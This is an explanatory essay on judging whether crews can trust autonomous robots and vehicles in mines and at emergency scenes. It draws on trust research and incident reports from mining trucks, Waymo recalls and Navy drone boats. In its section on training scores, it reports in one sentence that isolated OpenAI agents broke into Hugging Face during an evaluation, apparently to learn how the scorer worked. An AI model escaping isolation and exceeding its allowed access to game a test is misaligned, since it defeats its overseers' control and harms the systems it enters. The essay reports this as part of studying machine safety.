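# Assessing whether people can trust an autonomous machine they work beside in dangerous places

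## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

An autonomous robot or vehicle chooses its own actions to reach a goal that a person has set. Such machines now enter mines, burning buildings, contaminated sites and combat areas with human crews, and a wrong move or a wrong report from a machine can lead to injuries. Researchers in robotics and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask whether crews can depend on these machines, for which tasks and in which conditions. This is hard to judge because the machines sometimes act in ways their developers did not foresee.

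In a 2016 essay for The Conversation, *Can I trust my robot and should my robot trust me*, the space roboticist Riccardo Bevilacqua imagined an astronaut on a spacewalk, repairing damage to the outside of her spacecraft. A small autonomous spacecraft floats near her as a toolbox, and another robot clamps parts together until she can fasten them. She needs to know where the toolbox will move next and whether it is heading where she needs it. If a part comes loose, she and the machines have to keep out of each other's way. Bevilacqua had a similar problem at home. He could not predict what his robot vacuum cleaner would do, so he did not trust it, and he spent his time closing doors and clearing cables out of its way. He wrote that NASA had left some abilities of its Mars rovers unused because the engineers could not be sure what would happen if the rovers explored on their own.

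Mars rovers have since come to do much more of their own driving. Curiosity made about 6.2 percent of its travels autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), while its successor Perseverance had reached about 90 percent by its 1,312th Martian day. People still choose the general route. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes planners sending the rover toward a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, where its self-driving system finds a way between the boulders in roughly a third of the time other Mars rovers would have needed. Better driving software and greater confidence among the engineers presumably both played a part, but these figures do not separate the two. Nobody walks beside a rover on Mars, so a bad choice of route there endangers only the machine, while in a mine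 it can kill someone.

### A scout robot in a mine

In this invented case, smoke from a fire has filled a mine tunnel, and a rescue crew of five has to go in. A four-legged robot, the scout, goes ahead of them. It picks its own route and sends back reports on the gas in the air and the condition of the roof. The crew follows at a distance and uses those reports to plan its advance.

If the scout passes a pocket of carbon monoxide without reporting it, or reports a cracked roof as sound, five people walk into the danger. The scout can also hurt them directly, since it is a heavy machine in a narrow tunnel and may turn round when somebody is close behind. But a crew that ignores a good scout loses the warning it sent the scout to get.

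| Term | Meaning | In the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | A machine that selects its own actions toward a goal without a person commanding each one | The scout goes left around a rockfall, and nobody told it to |
| Learned policy | A rule for choosing actions that a training process fitted to data or practice, and that no programmer wrote out | The scout's choice of route comes from practice runs; no line of its code reads "keep to the left wall" |
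| Surprise | Behaviour that a named person (developer, assessor or crew member) did not expect in that situation, harmful or not | The scout halts at a puddle; this baffles the crew, but the developer has seen it before |
| Trust | A person's willingness to depend on another agent when that agent's failure could harm them | The crew leader is willing to walk under a roof that only the scout has examined |
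| Trustworthiness | The qualities of the agent that would justify such dependence | The scout finds loose roof nearly every time, in smoke as well as in clear air |
| Reliance | What a person does, as distinct from what they say they feel | The crew leader walks under the roof |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with the machine's real competence from one situation to the next | She accepts the scout's roof reports in clean air and sounds the roof by hand where dust has coated its camera |

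Some specialists dislike the first of these terms. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call it a misnomer in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a thermostat looks autonomous if its job is narrow enough. The paper divides the idea into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than NASA gave them freedom to use, which the paper calls under-reliance. Giving a machine freedom in a situation it isn't capable of handling is over-trust. The distinction is useful in the mine, where making the scout wait for an operator's approval at every junction reduces its self-directedness without changing its skill at junctions.

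"Trust" is harder to define. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition, arranges earlier definitions along a chain: beliefs about an agent produce an attitude toward it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, a person's sense that the agent will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) had defined it one step later in the chain, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The table follows this earlier definition because willingness takes the danger into account. A rescuer may think well of the scout and still refuse to walk behind it when an error would kill her.

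### Competence, belief and action

People who ask whether a crew can trust a machine often treat three questions as one: whether the machine is competent, whether the crew believes it is, and whether the crew acts on that belief at the right moments. The answers can differ, and each question needs its own evidence.

Competence here means the probability that the machine does a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions. "The scout is 95 percent reliable" has no meaning without all three. For example, the task could be to find loose roof, the standard to find every slab above a certain size, and the conditions smoke of a certain density.

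People can believe a machine is more or less competent than it is. In one accident that Lee and See cite, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. A crew might also base its belief on the machine's estimate of its own competence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to make this possible.

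People's beliefs about automation also do not reliably determine how they act. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Experiments on overtrust have found people following a robot that had already failed in front of them, but a trusting disposition does not reliably produce careless behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to sort people by their general complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See call the result unexpected, and one experiment is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to infer behaviour from a questionnaire.

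Researchers measure trust in different ways. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military teams of people and machines, lists surveys of attitude, recordings of brain activity and facial expression, and observations of whether people take a system's advice. Surveys give evidence of what people believe about a system, and observations of advice-taking give evidence of how they act, but neither shows whether the advice was any good.

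Lee and See define terms for describing whether people trust a machine at "the right moments". Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the scout's detection rate climbs from 50 to 99 percent and the crew leader's trust barely moves, her resolution is poor. Functional specificity means trusting each function separately, such as the scout's gas sensor and its judgement of the roof. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, dropping when dust settles on the camera and returning when somebody wipes it off. A crew could judge the scout correctly on average and still misjudge it at the one bend where a mistake would be dangerous.

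### From milk pumps to teammates

Experimental work on these questions goes back to the 1980s and to Muir, who adapted two accounts of trust between people to machines. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how she did this. Muir took three expectations from Barber: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will honour their duty to put other people's interests before their own when the situation demands it. She also took a sequence from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's work on close relationships, in which people first find a partner's acts predictable, then judge the partner's character dependable, and finally have faith that goes beyond the evidence. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order.

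In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied operators' trust using a simulated milk pasteurising plant, in which a pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. In Jieun Lee's later reconstruction, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as output, hotter milk was discarded and cooler milk was recirculated. Operators tried to produce as much good milk as possible and could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation,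 the less they monitored it.

Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. This became one of the best-known results in the field, but it has not held up well. When Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and tested twelve male students on it, a small group but larger than the original, dependability predicted trust best throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, reported the same failure to replicate and noted that their operators used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's had. Thirty years of living with automation may have changed how people approach a new machine, or the samples may have been too small to settle an order of stages. The link between perceived competence, trust and use looks like the safer finding to apply in a mine, although nobody in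 these experiments could get hurt.

Lee and See reorganised this material around what a person knows about the machine. Performance is what it does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether that way of working suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. A rescuer might know that the scout found nearly all the loose slabs in practice tunnels (performance), that it inspects the roof with a camera, which works poorly in dust (process), and that its makers designed it for mines, not warehouses (purpose). Trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these, and quite stable when it rests on several. If the machine follows a learned policy, nobody wrote out the rule, so the crew has less process to know and their trust depends more on the record of performance, which covers only the conditions that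 somebody has tried.

Lee and See wrote mostly about operators who supervise automation from a control position. Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Woods moved the discussion toward teamwork. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a team player, human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict the state and actions of the others. Woods calls a machine that fails at this "strong silent automation". It may do its own task very well and still give the people around it no sign of what it will do next. Bevilacqua's floating toolbox would be an example. But Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that much of the research on trust in machines still concerned automated systems and older expert systems, with notably less on autonomous systems or AI.

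### Whether "trust" is the right word

There is a respectable case for dropping the word "trust". When a rescuer trusts a colleague, she expects, among other things, that he will put her safety before his own convenience because he owes it to her, which is Barber's third item. The scout has no such obligation, so if it misses a crack, it has failed but hasn't betrayed anybody. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people are responsible for consequences. The milk-plant results also support dropping the word, since the operators' ratings depended mostly on perceived competence. If trust in a pump is an estimate of the pump's competence, then "estimated competence" and "reliance" would be enough, and nobody would be tempted to credit a robot with loyalty.

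People's behavior gives some reason to keep using the word "trust" for machines. Lee and See argue that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides their reliance on a machine when it is too complex to understand completely. *The dynamics of trust* describes simulated process control experiments that compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations. In the first experiment, the relationship between trust and handing over tasks had the same form in both cases, though it was weaker with human partners. This is some evidence that one concept of trust can apply to both, at least for decisions about who does which task.

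A plainer reason to keep the word "trust" as well is that "reliance" names only the behaviour. Suppose two rescuers follow the scout round a bend. One has judged it good at finding gas, while the other follows because the smoke is thickening and he has no time to do anything else. Their reliance is identical, but they will probably act differently once they have time to choose. An assessor who recorded only that they followed would miss this difference. "Trust" is therefore worth keeping in the narrow sense of willingness to depend, without implying that the machine has motives or obligations.

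The narrow sense of trust leaves out good faith in the full moral sense, but a rescue crew can still expect it from the people who built the scout and those who approved it. Lee and See observe that the public trusts engineers more because of the education and regulation behind their role than because of any individual's ability.

### Who decides what

The developer decides how to train the scout, which sensors it carries and what work it is meant for, and should know more than anyone about where it has failed. The assessor decides, on evidence, what the scout may do near the crew, and might be a safety manager at the mine, an officer of the rescue service or a regulator. The assessor also sets the operating envelope, meaning the conditions in which the scout is approved to work. The crew are the people who work physically near the scout and can be hurt by what it does or fails to do. They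 decide from minute to minute whether to follow it, stop it or ignore it.

These decisions depend on one another. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier who drives one truck in a partly unmanned convoy and needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. The developer has to build in a way to answer that question from the start, and testing has to confirm that the answer is right. The power to correct unexpected behaviour is also divided. If the scout turns left at a junction when everyone expected it to turn right, the crew can halt it and the assessor can bar it from junctions, but only the developer can change the policy that made it turn left.

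## Listing the ways the machine could surprise its developers and its crew

Before testing begins, the developer, the assessor and the crew can list things the scout might do that at least one of them would not expect. The assessor can then use the list to choose tests, and the crew can use it to decide which signs to watch for. Each entry has to name the people the behavior would surprise, because the developer and the crew know different things about the scout.

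### Who is surprised

In 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste on a night shift at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. A control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. A water cart with a human driver was coming the other way. According to the state regulator's account, WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the cart had a system for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. When the driver recognised the truck's path, they tried to get clear, but the two vehicles collided. The truck had detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. The driver had minor injuries.

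A machine can follow its specification exactly and still injure someone who had no good way to anticipate what it would do. Nobody in the control room would have found the truck's turn odd, because it took the route the operator had given it, over a road the mine had released for use. Whether a truck near staffed vehicles should stop sooner is debatable, but a reviewer who checked only whether it obeyed its instructions would have passed it.

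When a behaviour surprises only the crew, the developer already knows about it, and the mine can inform the crew with a sign, a briefing or a light on the machine. A behaviour that surprises the developer is more serious because it shows that the developer's understanding of the machine is wrong in at least one place. The developer's other predictions deserve less confidence until somebody finds out why. Sometimes the crew knows about a behaviour that the developer doesn't. Rescuers who have worked beside the scout for a month may know that it stops at hanging plastic sheets, while the developer has never seen it near one.

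### Conditions unlike the practice runs

Training fits a learned policy to a set of examples but doesn't determine what the policy will do with an input that resembles none of them. The policy will still produce an action, by extending whatever patterns happened to fit the examples. Suppose every flat, shiny surface in the scout's practice tunnels was a floor under a few centimetres of water. The scout may then walk onto a flooded shaft at its usual pace, and the crew would see nothing unusual until the scout went under.

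Reviewers can read a written rule and ask what happens if the floor turns out to be deep water. A learned policy has no written rule to examine, so they rely on test results. These cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and reviewers can learn little from them about how far performance drops in other conditions.

The final of the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA's contest for underground robots, let observers see such failures clearly. In September 2021 eight teams sent robots into an abandoned limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky, where DARPA had built mock tunnels, caverns and urban passages. Each team had an hour to find about 40 objects, and robots that went deep enough lost contact with their operators and had to continue alone. One four-legged robot lost its footing as it turned on a rocky slope, tumbled to the bottom, and took about 40 seconds to get up and resume exploring.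 Others fell on railway tracks, slipped off cliffs, retreated from fog or simply stopped. One repeatedly rammed a partition. Even Sebastian Scherer, whose team's robots covered 93 percent of the course, more than any other team's, had not expected tunnels so narrow or so many colours and textures that could fool an object detector.

Nobody was walking behind these robots in the contest, where a stalled robot lost points for its team. In a burning mine, a stalled robot may block the way out. Even the successful recovery would have endangered a rescuer who went to help, because the robot spent those 40 seconds extending and rotating its legs against the floor.

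A machine may also recognise a condition and respond badly to it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car might not have been able to cross the water, but it drove on at reduced speed. Waymo barred its cars from driving where and when such floods were likely while it worked on a repair. It later issued a software update, but another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, Waymos blocked intersections in San Francisco during heavy rain, apparently because they would not drive through the water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Anyone who had learned in the spring that these cars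 drive into floods would not have expected one to stop in the middle of the road in the autumn.

Written guidance for people can have the same kind of gap. Two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mining hub in Western Australia after heavy rain, which the company said had made the roads slick. No workers were present. Mining Technology noted that the state's code of practice for autonomous mining gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather.

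### A training score that rewards the wrong thing

Training improves the score the developer wrote down, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose that during practice runs the scout earns one point for each loose slab it reports, loses one for each false alarm, and gets nothing when it makes no report. If it gives a slab a probability *p* of being loose, a report is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A perfectly trained scout will therefore not report a slab it rates as 40 percent likely to be loose.

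The crew would want a very different rule. If missing a loose slab is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the scout should report whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 5 percent). The crew gets no warning about slabs that are between 5 and 50 percent likely to be loose, and they can't tell from the scout's silence whether the roof is sound. Design review would probably miss this, because everyone has agreed to judge the scout by its score, which is excellent.

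Software agents also surprise their developers. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents had apparently done this to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An observer sometimes can't tell whether a machine ranked its goals badly or failed to see something. In April 2026 Waymo's safety staff reviewed six events in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that closed a lane and into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in the May events the driving system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise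 the construction zone, or both. A road worker would see a car coming through the cones in either case, but an engineer has to know the cause, because better recognition of cones won't help a car that has recognised them and ranked something else higher.

Waymo's repair in June addressed both causes. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone again. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard in zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on the US 101 freeway had involved no injuries or collisions. Either the original diagnosis missed something, or the same behaviour could arise in more than one way.

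### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses, which the company traced to two features, each reasonable on its own. An older feature kept the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 added a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The new predictions sometimes caused the driving system to classify the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then moved the car on while the bus was still signalling. The first known case was on 22 September, and by mid-November there had been 12 citations and no collisions.

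A person at the roadside would have seen the car slow down properly and might have taken this as proof that it was responding correctly to the bus, but the dangerous part came a moment later. People reviewing a new prediction method will look at the quality of its predictions, and they have little reason to recheck an old feature that nobody has changed. Checking combinations of features is also a lot of work, because ten features make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before testing them in different weather. The interaction may not explain every case. The Austin Chronicle reported in spring 2026 that the Austin school district had issued at least 25 citations since the previous August, about twice the number that Waymo had linked to this fault.

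The US Navy's drone-boat tests of 2025 used parts from different companies. During a test off California in July, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters traced both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. That explanation came from one unnamed person, and the Navy and both companies declined to comment, so the causes remain uncertain. By another account of the towing accident, somebody had mistakenly sent the command that started the engine. In either case, the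 towed boat would have looked switched off to the captain.

Engineers use the term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour that arises from interactions between parts and is hard to predict from the parts themselves. Daniel Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, argues that each drone in a swarm can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. A developer measuring the swarm's success would then see an improvement, even though a soldier standing near one of the drones would be less able to predict where it was about to go.

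### Changes after release

Some machines keep adjusting themselves while they work. Say the scout estimates how often it slips on each kind of floor. After every crossing it multiplies the estimate for that floor by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if it slipped, and it avoids any floor with an estimate above 0.3. Wet shale starts at 0.05, and three slips in a row raise it to 0.145, then 0.23, then 0.31. A scout that went left over the shale on Monday now turns right at the same junction by Thursday, although nobody has given it a new instruction.

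The crew sees a familiar machine break a habit. They may wrongly suspect a fault, or a danger on the left that the scout has detected. The developer would not be surprised by the change if he knew about the three slips, but he may be far away and unaware of them. A second scout from the same batch, which has worked in a dry part of the mine, will still go left, so experience with one machine becomes a poor guide to the other.

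A review before release examines the machine as it is on that day. Even if the rule for updating the slip estimate is sensible and reviewers approve it, they can't check the estimates that will later steer the scout, because those don't exist yet. The developer's software updates can also change the machine's behaviour between shifts, as happened with the school buses.

### People who do what the designers did not assume

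*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mines department (DMIRS), describes a near miss with two driverless haul trucks. A communications trailer failed, network coverage shrank, and the two trucks stopped. They were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the system holds trucks back from such vehicles with what the report calls a safety bubble. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection and could not resume work on their own, so two operators went out to recover them by hand. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one that had lost communication, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off to carry out their last command, just as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the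 other moved out of the second truck's path.

Both trucks worked as designed, and so did the horn. The operators did not look at the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in, and the department suspected that earlier communication faults had dulled their sense of danger. The surprise required a failed trailer, a recovery procedure, and people with a reasonable but mistaken idea of why the trucks were standing still, so a review of the truck alone would not have found it.

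At emergency scenes, driverless cars encounter police, firefighters and medics who had no part in designing them. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Four or five more then queued at an intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles, but the cars moved only after responders contacted the company's remote staff. An Austin police lieutenant told the city council's committees that the cars obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers. Firefighters also described a Waymo that drove into a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose, and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water, as The Austin Chronicle reported.

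The harm in March seems to have been small. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that an officer got into the car on the blocked street and drove it away within a minute and a half of arriving. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the city's head of emergency medical services said he did not believe the delay had affected any patient, and that Waymo said the car had been making a U-turn to clear the way. To the ambulance crew, though, a car halfway through a U-turn looks much like one that is stuck.

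OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a car that held up responders for over three minutes while a remote dispatcher asked an officer for identification. This is a machine-written entry in an incident database, so it is weak evidence on its own. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that in November a driverless Waymo near San Francisco tried to go around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic so that others could clear debris. The officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back.

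In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) said that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", rejecting the excuse that they are too rare to design for. It described a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, which it called a "functional insufficiency". The same reasoning applies to the scout, which works only at emergency scenes.

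### When the robot does less than planned

Robin Murphy, who has worked on rescue robots for decades, at first assumed that all her robots would be autonomous. She told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that one of her group's biggest findings was that people and robots had to run operations together, because disasters vary too much for anyone to simulate the range of conditions. David Woods and colleagues turned her experience into a law, which Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues quote in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*: "any deployment of robotic systems will fall short of the target level of autonomy". Under this law, the shortfall creates or worsens a lack of ways for the robot to coordinate with the people who have the problem.

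This law is a maxim from the field rather than a measured regularity, and Perseverance's driving on Mars suggests that the gap can narrow with years of work. But the second half of the law matters a lot to a crew. A team that expects the scout to run by itself probably has nobody free to drive it, and may not have practised driving it. When Kruijff and colleagues had firefighters steer robots remotely through a mock tunnel accident, navigation took up about half of the firefighters' time. The researchers also found that operators who are unsure what to expect from a robot go back to remote control, whatever the robot could have done on its own. The list of surprises should therefore include the scout stopping and somebody having to take over.

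### Writing the list for the scout

The assessor can start by asking how each source of surprise could arise in this mine. What does the mine contain that the practice tunnels lacked? What did the training score reward? Which of the scout's features could act at the same time? What does the scout adjust by itself? What do rescuers do around it when they are tired or in a hurry? Each answer gives a condition for the first column of the table.

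The assessor then describes the condition separately to the developer and the crew, and asks each to write down, before hearing the other's answer, what they think the scout will do. If their answers differ, at least one of them will be surprised, and a short trial may show which. Both may be wrong even when they agree, so the assessor should ask what else the scout could do, including nothing.

The assessor uses the harm column to record who would get hurt and where that person would be standing. The last column lists the earliest warning sign a rescuer could see or hear from that position, in smoke and wearing a mask, which excludes warnings on the developer's laptop.

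| Condition | Possible behaviour | Who would be surprised | Harm | Earliest visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still water over a flooded shaft | Walks onto it as if it were wet floor | Developer and crew | A rescuer follows the scout's route and falls in | None from the scout, which keeps its normal pace |
| A slab that the scout rates as 40 percent likely to be loose | Sends no report | Crew, and the developer unless someone has worked through the scoring | Rock falls on people who believe the roof is sound | None |
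| Radio contact drops and returns | Stands still, then resumes its last route | Crew | It strikes a rescuer who has walked up to it | Its light still shows "waiting" and not "off" |
| A rescuer hurries up behind it | A feature for keeping out of people's way sends it ahead before it has finished checking the roof | Developer and crew | The crew walks under a stretch that nothing has examined | It speeds up as the person approaches |
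| Three slips on wet shale | Takes the other gallery at a familiar junction | Crew | The crew loses the scout, or waits for it in bad air | It pauses where it used to walk straight on |
| A rescuer waves it back by hand | Keeps going | Crew | It blocks a passage that a stretcher team needs | No change of pace after the signal |
| Loose rock on a slope | Falls, then swings its legs to get up | Rescuers new to the scout | A blow to anyone who comes to help | It tilts and its feet begin to slide |
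| Thick smoke | Stops and needs a person to drive it | Crew | One rescuer fewer for the search, and more time in danger | Shorter steps and repeated halts |

These entries are invented, but most resemble one of the accidents above. The rows with "none" in the last column need attention first. Telling the crew to stay alert won't help in those cases, so the assessor has to find a protection that works without a warning, such as having someone sound the roof by hand or probe standing water before anyone steps in it.

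The table leaves out surprises that nobody has imagined. The people who fill it in can find more by inviting rescuers from other mines and by adding every odd thing the scout does on shift, harmless or not. However many rows they fill, they cannot tell how many are missing. A repair may also fail to fix a listed problem, as happened with the cars in the construction zone in November. An assessor can reasonably use a long list as a source of tests, but not as evidence that the scout is safe in every situation outside it. For unlisted cases, the crew needs precautions that don't depend on predicting the scout, and the simplest is to stay out of its reach while it can move.

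## What people in dangerous jobs rely on when they trust a colleague

A crew will go into a burning mine with a new rescuer even though nobody has listed everything she might do there, so they must be relying on something else. An assessor who wants to send the autonomous scout in with them has to know what that is, and whether a machine can supply it or needs a substitute. Most of the evidence comes from firefighters, airline pilots and volunteers who search mountains with dogs.

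### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and proposed that people judge a colleague by three qualities. Ability is skill at the relevant kind of task. Benevolence is concern for the person deciding whether to trust, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity means following principles that this person accepts, such as telling the truth and keeping promises.

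A crew leader who walks under a roof that a new man has checked could be wrong to trust him for any of three reasons. He may be unable to hear the difference between solid and loose rock when he taps it. He may hear the difference but not care much what happens to her. Or he may be skilled and fond of her, but skip the last few slabs at the end of a long shift and say he checked them all. Any of these could lead to the roof falling on her, but a training course would help only with the first.

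In the model, a worker's willingness to depend on a colleague comes from her view of his ability, benevolence and integrity, combined with her general readiness to trust people. She then weighs that willingness against the risk, so she might accept his word about a storeroom but not about the escape route. The outcome changes her view of him. Colquitt, Scott and LePine, who tested the model in a meta-analysis, connect it with an older division of trustworthiness into competence and character. Benevolence and integrity both belong to character, which makes the model awkward to apply to a machine.

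Character appears to matter a great deal in dangerous work. In *Trust in Typical and High-Reliability Contexts* (2011), Colquitt, LePine and colleagues studied firefighters' trust in their coworkers separately for routine tasks and for dangerous, unpredictable ones. For dangerous tasks, trust depended on a coworker's integrity, while for routine tasks it also depended on the coworker's benevolence and on how much the firefighter identified with them. Trust for dangerous tasks predicted performance better where dangerous calls were more frequent.

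Benevolence was not associated with trust during fires, even though a partner's help there could save a life. Perhaps a kind partner is little use in a fire if he gets frightened and abandons the plan, while in the station kindness makes daily life easier. The study found associations in one occupation, so it can't establish the reason for this difference.

For *Factors that contribute to trustworthiness across levels of authority in wildland fire*, Rapp and Wilson (2022) interviewed 27 fire managers about their supervisors and subordinates. The managers valued ability and integrity in both, but they valued benevolence more in a supervisor than in a subordinate. They also valued predictability, which the 1995 model doesn't list as a separate quality. If the scout's place in the crew resembles a subordinate's, its lack of benevolence may be less of an obstacle to trust than it first seems.

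### Judging a colleague whom nobody has seen in a fire

Firefighters say the best way to judge a colleague is to fight a fire with him, but they seldom get the chance. Only about 4 percent of calls to US fire stations concern fires, and one man studied by Pratt, Lepisto and Dane (2019) had served for almost two years without a fire. Their paper, *The Hidden Side of Trust*, examines how firefighters decide whom to trust in the meantime. They conducted 63 interviews and spent 65 hours watching crews shop, cook, clean and answer calls.

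The firefighters judged whether to trust a colleague by whatever they could see at the station, such as how he stowed his gear and whether he helped with dinner. One firefighter lost confidence in a recruit of about six months as soon as the recruit said he didn't clean toilets. Crew members quickly sorted each other into types, such as the "worker" and the "paycheck", who was there for the salary and the time off. They also told stories about how each type behaves at a fire, which they had usually heard from somebody else.

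This reasoning starts from evidence as remote as a dirty toilet, and Pratt and colleagues call its last step a leap of faith. The leap may not be foolish, since in a survey of Californian firefighters, those who regarded the work as a calling scored higher on altruism and were more likely to have been nominated for a valour award. But the nominations are weak confirmation, because they may themselves depend on what colleagues think of someone. The researchers also found that once a firefighter had a label, new evidence did little to change it.

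Judging how a colleague will do one task by how he does another works, as far as it does, because the same person does both. If he is careless with his air tank in the morning, he may be careless with it at night. A scout robot may have one learned policy for parking at its charging dock and another for examining the roof for cracks. If so, the crew can't judge how well it inspects the roof by how neatly it parks.

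### Predicting and directing a partner

The 1995 model describes what one person thinks of another, but it covers little of how two people coordinate, such as when they carry a stretcher through a doorway. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions in the field, addressed that problem with Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2005). They consider work a joint activity when people intend to do it together and what each one does depends on what the others do.

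Partners in a joint activity have to be able to predict one another. When two rescuers carry a stretcher, the one at the back can't see the floor, so she relies on the man in front to slow down before a step. Partners also have to be able to direct one another, so he moves left when she says "left", and she stops when he says "stop". They need common ground too, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. If both know that the second door is locked, neither has to mention it. All of this depends on an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep cooperating, which includes warning the other person before letting go of the stretcher.

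People lose common ground as conditions change and have to keep re-establishing it. This becomes dangerous when one partner wrongly thinks the other knows something. In the collision with the water cart in Western Australia, for example, the control room knew which way the driverless truck would turn, but the cart's driver did not.

Repairs also take time and breath, and people in masks are short of both. Crew members who can anticipate each other's moves need to talk less. This is one reason to expect people who have worked together to do better than equally skilled strangers.

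### What time together adds

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three people of the same gender. Those who had trained in a group stayed in that group, while those who had trained individually joined new ones. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

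Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the sessions and attributed the difference mainly to transactive memory, a group's shared sense of who knows what. If one member remembers the wiring and another the order of the parts, nobody has to remember everything, provided each knows whom to ask and believes the answer. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field research since then has consistently linked transactive memory with better performance by work groups. A rescue crew with the scout similarly needs to know which reports to accept from it and which to get from the woman with the good ear for loose rock. But mistakes in building a radio don't put anyone in danger, so the experiment is indirect evidence about work in a mine.

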